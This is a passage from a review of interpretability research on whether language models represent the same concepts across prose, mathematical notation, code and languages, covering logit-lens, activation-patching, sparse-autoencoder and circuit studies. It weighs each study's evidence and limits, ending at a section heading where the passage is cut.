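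Different methods can also give different answers for the same hidden states. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a method that identifies the language whose typical hidden states are most similar to a given one, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, for example, it still strongly favoured English when the comparison of hidden states already favoured the language of the task. A hidden state can thus be close to an English word in the unembedding while resembling the model's usual hidden states for Turkish or French.

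Some of the English in middle layers has little to do with concepts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured the total probability of English function words, such as "the" and "of", when the output was supposed to be in Nynorsk, one of Norwegian's two written forms. It rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. Swapping hidden states between runs gave similar results, and the study concludes that the model defaults to English and other common Latin-script languages before it settles on the required one. The intermediate text need not be English. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) finds fragments of romanised words in the last ten layers.

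"And" is also a function word, so its appearance after list commas may be another case of this default. The default cannot explain why "interval" and "until" appear for a range in Rust, or why a sentence is closer to the correct formula than to one with the names swapped. A partly shared representation explains these cases better. The English words describe some of that representation's content, but they aren't evidence that it came from English words.

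The evidence from newer models is limited. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking on science questions, competition mathematics and programming tasks. Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than the other two. In the last few layers, Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking away from it, so models with similar middle layers can differ at the end. The study examined only the first token of each model's written reasoning, and it measured which language the model favoured, not whether the model represented a concept the same way across tasks.

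Size alone does not seem to change the pattern of languages, since Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern in models with 70 billion parameters as in those with 7 or 8 billion. But their experiments on list commas, function arguments and `range` used only Llama-2, and the later studies of code used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Repeating the experiments on the best current models would require access to their hidden states, which companies generally do not give to outside researchers.

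## Swapping one concept between prose, notation and code

Wu and colleagues gave up comparing Python functions with English descriptions because the two matched too loosely. Yuan and Su avoided this problem by generating their own texts for 18 concepts, each in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a terse step-by-step format. They used three examples per concept in each format, for a total of 324 texts. The concepts come from arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and space, and include remainders, De Morgan's laws, set intersection, confounding and mental rotation. They tested GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

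The match between forms is still imperfect. One of the concepts is modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and P together give Q. The English example applies the rule to a specific case, concluding that the ground is wet because it is raining. The mathematical version, P → Q, P ⊢ Q, states the rule in general, and the Python version, `def modus_ponens(p, q): return q if p else None`, defines a function without running it. Only the code contains the name of the concept. If the other programs also name their concepts, the Python examples of one concept could have similar hidden states for that reason alone.

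### Form and concept in the hidden states

Yuan and Su used *representational similarity analysis* to find out what the hidden states group by. They took the last token's hidden state for each text and recorded the distance between every pair in a table. In a second table, they entered 0 for each pair of texts that share a concept and 1 for every other pair. They then computed the rank correlation between the two tables. At each model's best layer, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.20. When the second table recorded shared form instead of shared concept, it was between 0.43 and 0.53. The hidden states therefore depend more on whether a text is Python or French than on whether it is about remainders or rotation.

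The difference is smaller than it looks, because the two correlations have different maximum values. If a fraction *q* of the pairs match, perfect grouping gives a rank correlation of about √(3*q*(1 − *q*)). About 5 per cent of the pairs share a concept and 16 per cent share a form, so the maximum is 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form. The concept correlation reaches 26 to 52 per cent of its maximum, and the form correlation reaches 67 to 82 per cent.

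Yuan and Su also trained probes to identify the concept from the hidden states for one form, then tested them on another form. Accuracy was 33 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 53 to 60 per cent for the other models, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing among 18 concepts. Tokens shared between the forms may explain some of this success. For instance, one of the English examples, "Find gcd(48, 18)", already looks like code.

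A classifier that sees only the characters of each text would show how much such clues contribute. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier of this kind with probes on hidden states, testing both on the roles that variables play in programs. For variables that hold the best value found so far, the classifier scored 0.90 and the probes scored 0.95, where guessing gives 0.50. Most of the signal was therefore available from the characters alone.

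### Ten directions from concept averages

If form dominates the hidden states, a shared representation of concepts may occupy only a small part of them. Yuan and Su looked for that part by averaging. Suppose the hidden state for concept *c* in form *f* is a sum:

*h*(*c*, *f*) = *m* + *a*(*c*) + *b*(*f*) + *r*(*c*, *f*)

Here *m* is the average over all the texts, *a* is the concept's contribution, *b* is the form's contribution, and *r* is the remainder. When we average over all six forms, *b* contributes the same amount to every concept. Subtracting one concept's average from another's therefore cancels *m* and *b*, leaving the difference between the two concepts' *a* terms plus some leftover *r*.

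The 18 averages differ in at most 17 directions. Yuan and Su used principal component analysis to find the ten that account for the most variance, about 85 to 87 per cent. Within these directions, the correlation with concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to its maximum of 0.39, and the correlation with form fell to 0.12 or less.

The averages came from the same texts, so a better test uses concepts that weren't used to choose the directions. With nine concepts held out, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.33, compared with a maximum of about 0.53 for nine concepts. The directions therefore separate new concepts fairly well, but far from perfectly. They may also partly separate topics, since texts about compass directions differ from texts about sets in much more than the form of reasoning.

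To test whether the directions matter to the model, Yuan and Su patched them from one form (the source) into another (the target):

*h*(patched) = *h*(target) + *B*ᵀ*B* (*h*(source) − *h*(target))

The ten rows of *B* are the concept directions, and multiplying by *B*ᵀ*B* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. The patch therefore replaces ten coordinates of the target's hidden state and leaves the rest alone. They then counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. For comparison, they patched the ten directions in which hidden states vary most, and the whole hidden state. The table gives the overlap in per cent:

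| Model | Concept directions | Stated 95% interval | Top-variance directions | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 90.4 | 82–89 | 64.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.2 | 87–90 | 59.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 87–90 | 63.2 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.5 | 91–94 | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 89–92 | 64.1 | 46.5 |

Yuan and Su conclude that the ten directions carry concept information that works in every form, and call them "causally sufficient" for reasoning across forms.

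### Why high overlap is weak evidence

The results don't support that conclusion, because the source and target always express the same concept. If the ten directions isolated the concept perfectly, both hidden states would have the same coordinates along them, and the difference in the patching equation would be zero. The patch would then do nothing, so overlap would be 100 per cent whether or not the model used the concept.

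The control with random directions has the same problem. Patching ten random directions gave an overlap of about 99 per cent, higher than for the concept directions. Yuan and Su explain that random directions carry almost no information, so replacing them changes almost nothing. That is reasonable, but it means that high overlap shows only that a patch did little damage. On average, ten random directions contain 10/*D* of the squared difference between two hidden states of *D* numbers, which is between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent in these models. The top-variance directions contain much more of it, and the whole state contains all of it. The overlap scores could therefore reflect only how much each patch changed the hidden state. Random patches that change it as much as the concept patches do would help to rule this out.

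Deleting directions is more informative, since it shows whether the model's output depends on them. Deleting the concept directions changed the output by 0.05 to 0.43, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Deleting five directions that distinguish forms changed it by 0.70 to 2.02, so the concept directions have a small effect by comparison. Mistral-7B had the highest overlap after patching and changed least after deletion, while GPT-2 XL had the lowest overlap and changed most. High overlap may therefore be partly due to the directions having little effect on the output.

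Where the patch goes also affects the result. *Separating Tongue from Thought* replaced the last token's hidden state in a translation prompt with one from a prompt that listed random words in random languages. In layers 0 to 11 of Llama 2 7B, this did not worsen the translations. The prompt still contained the word to be translated, and later layers could retrieve it from there. Yuan and Su also patched only the last position, and found the most overlap in the earlier layers.

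In all five models, the main estimate lies above its own 95 per cent interval. Yuan and Su computed the intervals by resampling the concepts, which should normally give a range around the estimate. The estimates and intervals may describe different sets of patches. A breakdown by subject, covering only English-to-mathematics patches at Mistral-7B's best layer, reports the same 95.5 per cent average as the main result. If the main estimates come from this favourable case and the intervals from a wider set, the true overlap across forms is lower than 90 to 96 per cent.

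### Changing the concept and checking the answer

A stronger test would patch in a different concept and check that the answer changes to match. Suppose a model is about to complete `47 % 7 ==`, whose answer is the remainder, 5, and we patch in part of the hidden state from the prompt "the quotient when 60 is divided by 8 is", whose answer is 7. If the model then writes `7`, the patch transferred the finished answer. If it writes `6`, the quotient when 47 is divided by 7, the patch changed the operation but not the numbers.

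*Separating Tongue from Thought* describes a test of this kind for natural languages. One prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the other asks it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers inserted the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they inserted it at layer 11 or earlier, the model still output the Chinese word for "lemon". From about layer 12 to layer 16, it output "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), and at later layers "libro" (Italian for "book"). The model therefore determines the output language at an earlier layer than the concept, and a patch can change the language without changing the concept.

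They next tried to change only the concept by patching the last token of the word to be translated, rather than the last token of the prompt, in a chosen layer and all later ones. When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". This output combined the source prompt's concept with the target prompt's language, as the sharing claim predicts.

This could still work if the model had a separate way of translating each pair of languages. To test this, the researchers averaged the hidden states for BOOK over prompts with five input languages and five output languages. Averaging made the correct Chinese word more probable, so the states did not interfere with one another. Averaging over different example words within one pair of languages did not help in this way. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter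 version of Llama 2. When the researchers inserted the averaged states into a prompt asking for a definition, Llama 2 7B defined the concept about as well as when given the word itself.

These results are much stronger evidence for a shared representation than a high overlap is, because only the patched concept could explain the model's answer. However, the concepts were simple. They came from a list of 200 words for things that can be drawn, such as "book" and "lemon", and included no theorems or algorithms.

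### Numbers that share a structure but not directions

Numbers are a good test case for technical material because they occur in all kinds of text and have exact relations to one another. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave four models sentences containing the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits or words. The sentences used each number in different ways, as in "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three."

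In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the main directions in the hidden states for one task usually accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation in those for another. But after a linear transformation of both sets of hidden states, the correlations between them were typically 0.80 to 0.90. Digits and number words also occupied separate regions, in roughly parallel arrangements. Hu and colleagues conclude that the tasks share the relations between numbers rather than the hidden states themselves. However, such correlations tend to be high when there are few examples and many dimensions, and the study did not intervene on the models to test whether they use the shared structure.

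In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) intervened on Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images. They gave it sums and differences between 0 and 99, either typed or drawn as a picture. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they searched for 22 directions in the model's activations along which copying values from another problem would make the model give that problem's answer. These patches produced the complete new answer in about 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

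When the directions for typed problems were used on pictures, or the other way round, they scored 53.2 for problems with the same operation, on a scale where random directions score 0 and a condition's own directions score 100. Fitting a rotation from one set of directions to the other raised the score to 71.8, and also rescaling the result raised it to 91.4. Rescaling without rotation scored only 0.6. The model therefore arranges the numbers in much the same way for text and images, but along partly different directions.

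Juan and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of problem look alike only because the model is about to write the same digit. They split the 22 directions into nine that affect the choice of the next digit and 13 that the unembedding cannot read. When both sets carried 52, the model usually wrote 52. When the nine carried 52 and the 13 carried 57, it still wrote 5 first, but its top prediction for the next digit was 7 in 77.6 per cent of cases. The 13 directions therefore contain more than the next token. They may still contain only a finished answer, since the patches were at layer 43 of 48. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern.

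If a model represents a concept along different directions in prose and code, averaging the two blurs the concept, and patching one into the other can fail even though the structure is the same. As with the two copies of English, a rotation fitted by researchers doesn't show that the model itself can convert between them.

The text used to train a probe affects how well the probe transfers between prose and notation. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read numbers from the hidden states of a small Llama model. Probes trained on ordinary prose also worked on artificial mathematical expressions, but probes trained on the expressions did not work well on prose, probably because they relied on regularities that hold only in such simple text. A failure to transfer may therefore come from the probe rather than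 the model.

### Moving an operation instead of an answer

Patching numbers is a weak test of whether a model shares an *operation*, because a number can be the finished answer to a problem. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried to move an operation between two sets of symbols in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the integer 3, Shan subtracted the hidden state for "next" from the one for "previous", then added the difference to the hidden state for a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the operation, the answer should move from "j" towards "h". The numbers and letters don't correspond in the usual order, so the model can't copy the answer for 3.

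Shan compared the patch's effect with the effects of the difference for a wrong operation and of 32 random directions of equal length. Shan also applied the patch in layers 20 and 21, just before patches began to carry over finished answers. Of 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbols and operations, only the one from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters passed on both sets of test data. Many of the others were never patched because the model did not perform the operations accurately enough. The result shows that a model can reuse an operation across notations, but gives little idea of how often it does.

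A representation that is similar across forms may also have little effect on the model's answers. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as antonym and cause, in open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They used patching to find the *attention heads* (units that work in parallel within each attention step) that most affected the answer, and similarity analysis to find the heads whose outputs for the same relation were most alike across all formats. In four models with up to 72 billion parameters, the top five heads from the two methods did not overlap.

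The two kinds of head also had different effects when used for steering. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was given a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". Adding the answer-driving heads' output from open questions in English raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Their output from French questions made French antonyms more likely, and their output from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely. The format-independent heads' output raised the probability of "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points, but had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of antonyms. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the format-independent heads may detect a relation while other heads apply it, or that they may be a backup.

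Yuan and Su chose their ten directions because they were similar across forms, so the directions may resemble the format-independent heads. Deleting the directions had a small effect, which is consistent with this resemblance, but neither study compared the directions with the heads.

### Is code further from prose than mathematics is?

When Yuan and Su patched the whole hidden state, the overlap averaged over layers was 65 to 73 per cent from English into mathematical notation, but only 16 to 22 per cent from English into Python. They attribute the gap to the difference between declarative text, which states that something is true, and procedural text, which gives steps to carry out. They also suggest that safety training in English prose may work less well on harmful requests written as code.

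Their results for Chinese count against this explanation. In all five models, patching English into Chinese gave a lower overlap (27 to 50 per cent) than patching English into mathematics. If overlap measured shared meaning, Chinese should be the closest match, because the Chinese texts are prose and mean the same as the English ones. But the likely next tokens after a Chinese sentence are mostly Chinese, and an English hidden state makes different ones likely. After a Python function, the likely next tokens probably include a line break or another definition. Overlap therefore partly depends on which tokens can come next, so it could be low for code even if the concept were the same.

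Another measure from the same study shows almost no divide. It compares the pattern of similarities within one form with the pattern in another, and its maximum is 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.84 between natural languages and 0.82 between prose, mathematics and code. The 0.82 is an average that includes the comparison of prose with mathematics, so it could hide a lower score for code. Scores of this kind can also be too high with only 54 texts per form.

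Giving every form the same answer avoids the problem of different next tokens. Naganna and colleagues wrote arithmetic in symbols, as word problems and in Python, so that the next token was always a single number. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, they copied the values of the shared arithmetic neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures for addition and subtraction.

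For these problems at least, the model uses some of the same components for prose and code, which would be unexpected if it handled declarative and procedural text entirely separately. However, both runs had the same numbers and correct answer, and the neurons were in the second half of the model, where a probe could already read the answer, so the patch may have carried the result of the calculation rather than the calculation. As a control, Naganna and colleagues also copied values from problems with different numbers. If the patched answer followed those numbers, that would show that the patch carried a number rather than only restoring a general ability to do arithmetic.

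A rotation could also help explain the low overlap with code. English and Python might represent a concept in the same arrangement but along different directions, as text and images do for numbers. If so, replacing the hidden state without a rotation would fail. But when Diera and colleagues fitted rotations between descriptions and programs, they still rarely found the right program, so rotation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap may be real for concepts that have no single answer in common, but the evidence so far doesn't show that procedural text causes it.

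Within code, there is better evidence that models separate what a program does from how it is written. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* reports that steering can change a program's function, programming language and implementation strategy independently. Researchers could combine a steering direction for a language with one for a function, even when the prompt mentioned neither.

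Steering smaller details is less reliable. When Vasson and colleagues steered Gemma models with 2 to 12 billion parameters using directions for variable roles, the models often wrote a variable with the intended role but broke the program. Among changes that kept the program working, the role directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

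## Internal features that respond to one concept in several kinds of text

In most of the patching experiments, researchers chose the concepts in advance, such as modus ponens or LEMON. Researchers can instead have an algorithm search a model's hidden states for directions, then look at which texts activate each one. They call a direction a *feature* if it activates for a recognisable kind of content. A feature that responds to eyes both in English sentences and in drawings made of code would support the sharing claim, provided that the model also uses it.

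### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A hidden state with 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a large model's training text contains far more concepts than that. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, models represent extra features by using directions that are almost at right angles. The cosine of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, so such features interfere very little if only a few are active at once.

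*Sparse autoencoders*, which Peng and colleagues used to compare collections of text, try to recover these features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. An *encoder* first turns the hidden state *x* into an activation for each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

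A *decoder* then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the features' directions *d*ᵢ and a constant vector *c*:

*x*′ = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts *e*, *b*, *d* and *c* to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favors reconstructing each hidden state from few features. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations.

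For example, suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (1.2, 1.6). Activating the first two directions by 1.2 and 1.6 rebuilds the hidden state exactly, with a penalty of 2.8λ. Activating only the third by 2 also rebuilds it exactly, but with a penalty of 2λ, so training favours the single feature. This preference doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses the direction to represent one concept.

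The largest of the three autoencoders had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and the rebuilt hidden states accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. Rare concepts often had no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. So the lack of a feature for an obscure theorem is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

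### Features for code

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in directions written in English. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so it seems to represent errors in code rather than typos. Strengthening the feature made the model produce an error message for a correct program, and suppressing it made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the fault.

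Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, whatever their names. It was active on a function called `bar` if `bar` added its inputs or called another function that did, but not if it multiplied them. Strengthening this feature made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model can therefore represent what a function does even when the name doesn't describe it, at least for something as simple as addition.

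Templeton and colleagues also report features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to general discussion of such vulnerabilities. This is the kind of link between code and prose that the sharing claim predicts. But many features were narrower. Some features for Python syntax also responded to Java, which has similar syntax, but not to Haskell, which is much less similar. The error feature was the only concrete example the team had found of an abstract code feature that spans many programming languages.

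### Eyes and smiles in drawings made of text

Anthropic researchers Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) later looked for features that respond to pictures written as text, and reported the results in *Circuits Updates*. They had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and in SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. They removed all comments and descriptions from the drawings. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single feature responded to the eyes in both drawings and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

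The feature depended on context and did not simply match `@` or `circle`. A single `@` did not activate it, but two `@` signs did if they came after an underscore and a few slashes that formed the top of a head. In SVG, the feature responded to a small circle as an eye only after a larger circle had established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start of the drawing, before anything showed it was a face, the eyes no longer activated the feature, as one would expect of a model that processes text from left to right.

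The researchers also tested a more complicated drawing of a dog on the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant). The same eye, mouth and nose features that responded to the ASCII face responded to the dog, and each was most active in the right place. But the eye feature also responded to the ears and nose, and after the researchers moved the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature was active until they moved the nose after the eyes in the code.

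To test whether features also affect what the model draws, Tarng and colleagues gave the same model the code for a smiley face and asked for a drawing in a similar style. They then steered it with features they had found using ordinary sentences about subjects such as smiles and cats. Suppressing a feature that normally makes the word "smile" more likely turned the smile into a frown, and suppressing it half as strongly made the mouth a straight line. Suppressing the feature had a similar effect on an ASCII face. Strengthening a feature for cats added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

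The smile is the most informative case. In the code given to the model, the mouth is a curve whose ends are 60 units from the top of the picture and whose middle bends towards a point 80 units from the top. To draw a frown, the middle has to bend towards a point less than 60 units from the top. Making the word "smile" less likely would not change that number, so the later layers must have converted the feature into something suitable for SVG. This is stronger evidence than steering `range`, where `0` may already have been the model's second choice.

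The drawings had no labels, so the model did not need the word "eye" to recognise one. This counts against string matching as an explanation of these results, but it is only weak evidence against the vocabulary claim, since the model may have learned the link during training from drawings whose comments name their parts. The code also contained English words such as "circle" and "yellow", and the feature was sensitive to the colour of the circles.

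Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The study shows selected examples, without success rates or comparisons with random directions. It mostly covers concrete objects and does not investigate how the features become active. Features that promote a word were better for steering than features that detect the thing it names in the input. Similarly, Opiełka and colleagues found that the attention heads that represent a relation differ from those that apply it.

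### Circuits that work in several languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how features together lead a model from a question to an answer, which individual features don't show. The team built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing its neurons with 30 million features and leaving attention unchanged. They traced which features influenced one another and the answer, then tested these chains of features, called *circuits*, by changing the same features in the original model.

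In one experiment, Haiku had to complete sentences in English, French and Chinese with the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" in the same way produced the opposite of "hot", also in the language of the prompt, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features worked only at about four times their normal strength, so the model was not in an entirely natural state.

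Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active in paragraphs and their translations. A paragraph and its translation shared more features than two unrelated paragraphs did, mainly in the middle layers. The overlap was larger in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs whose languages don't share an alphabet. Larger models may therefore depend less on common spelling, though translations in the training data could also have provided the links. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and likewise found very similar features across languages, which the models then decoded in language-specific ways.

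### Mathematics in notation and in words

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses one addition feature in several kinds of text. The feature is for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it helps the model work out that 36 + 59 ends in 5. It is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and the next number is 45. Academic citations activate it too. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and if the year before the first volume was 1959, the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

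The citation contains no plus sign and no word for addition, so the model can reuse part of a calculation even when the text lacks the operation's usual name or symbol. The study also traces `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, a line of Python that Haiku correctly completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 both push towards the answer 9 and pass the 9 on to the multiplication. Other features that track the kind of expression help the model choose between answering 9 and multiplying it.

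Evidence for features that respond to one mathematical concept in both notation and prose is otherwise thin, and most of it concerns arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) located the circuits that models use for problems such as "2+5" and for the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models solved the numerical versions almost perfectly but did substantially worse on the verbal ones. They tended to do better on verbal problems when the verbal circuit overlapped more with the numerical one. The overlap predicted which languages were harder, which models generalised best and which individual problems the models solved.

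This is a correlation, so the overlap could result from reading the words correctly rather than cause the right answer. The correlation also means that studies of correct answers alone may overestimate the overlap. For example, Naganna and colleagues found that a probe could first decode the answer reliably at about the same layer in symbols, code and word problems, but they kept only problems that the model answered correctly. None of these studies tests whether one feature responds to a theorem, such as Bayes' theorem, both when it is written as a formula and when it is described in words.

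### Loops and functions in Python and Rust

For programming, Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, examined many more concepts, 58 from Python and 57 from Rust, in two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Wilam studied individual neurons instead of training an autoencoder. For each concept, one set of varied prompts contained the construct, such as a `for` loop. A second set used the same keyword outside its normal role, for example in a comment, a string or a variable name. Wilam counted a neuron as specific to the concept if it was active on every prompt in the first set and not on the second.

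Constructs ranked similarly in the two models by number of dedicated neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the clearest signals were at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The similar rankings fit the convergence view, though similar training data could also explain them.

Wilam then compared constructs that play equivalent roles in the two programming languages. The table gives the overlap in their dedicated neurons, as a percentage of the smaller set:

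| Construct | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5 | 34.0 |
| Branching | 51.7 | 27.1 |
| Return | 50.3 | 17.7 |
| Type definition | 43.4 | 14.6 |
| Loop control | 33.0 | 28.9 |
| Module import | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Function definition | 14.9 | 3.8 |

Shared keywords may affect the overlap. Python and Rust use mostly the same words for iteration, branching, return and loop control, where the overlap averages 47 per cent in DeepSeek and 27 per cent in Qwen. They use different words for the other three constructs, such as `def` and `fn` for functions, where the averages are 28 and 10 per cent. This fits the vocabulary claim, but seven pairs are too few to separate the effect of keywords from that of other differences in syntax. Wilam attributes the low overlap in function definitions to surface forms that differ too much, since Python marks a function's body with indentation and Rust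 with braces.

The method also can't show whether code and prose share a representation. If a neuron responds both to a `for` loop and to the word "for" in a comment about loops, Wilam counts this as a response to the keyword and excludes the neuron from the concept. This excludes neurons that only detect the word, but it could also exclude neurons that link code to its explanation.

Evidence that the models use these neurons is limited to Python in Qwen. Setting them to zero had a clearly selective effect for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, and a marginal one for function definitions and `for` loops. For `break`, the effect was less selective than that of removing random neurons. Wilam did not run this test on Rust, so the neurons that the two languages share may not have the same role in both.

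### Could random features look just as good?

A dictionary with tens of thousands or millions of features will contain some that match almost any concept by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how serious this problem is. They first created artificial hidden states by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71 per cent of the variance, but one recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones.

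They then trained autoencoders on real models while preventing part of each from learning. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move only slightly. In a third, the encoder weights *e*ᵢ, which determine what activates each feature, stayed random. These are the scores for one type of autoencoder on the small model Gemma-2-2B:

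| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the second column, so full training adds surprisingly little. The partly random versions also produced features with sensible descriptions. These descriptions predicted feature activity with an average score of 0.88 with nearly fixed directions, compared with 0.90 with full training. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses the feature.

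No single restricted version matches the trained autoencoder on every measure, so the study doesn't show that trained features are no better than random ones. In the statistical tests, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

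The most important fact about the eye feature is which texts activate it, and this depends on the encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had a description score above 0.7, so sensible labels seem to depend partly on learning. The tests on rearranged drawings also make a chance match less likely. Counting the features in a partly random dictionary that respond to eyes in SVG, ASCII and prose would directly test how likely such a match is.

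### Labels and what they leave out

Researchers usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it most. Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 such texts per feature and had it write the description. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, sets a stricter standard by requiring an interpretable feature's values to correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The top texts can't show that a feature meets this standard, because they leave out texts that activate it weakly and relevant texts that don't activate it at all.

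Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from weak to strong, fitted the feature's label. Strong activations fitted well and weak ones less so; for example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. They respond that the strongest activations affect the studied model's behaviour most. They had more difficulty measuring how often a feature fails to respond to its concept, but the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several languages.

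Even a well-labelled feature may have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in next-token scores. The changes rarely pointed in a consistent direction. They were more orderly for features tied to facts, such as a city's country, than for features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

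This is a problem for steering, but not necessarily for the claim that different kinds of text share features. If a feature represents a smile in both prose and SVG, removing it should affect words in prose and coordinates in SVG. Similarly, a feature for addition should make different numbers more likely in different problems. The better test is whether each change fits its context, as it did when the publication year changed from 1995 to 1998.

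### Shared features that models can't always exchange

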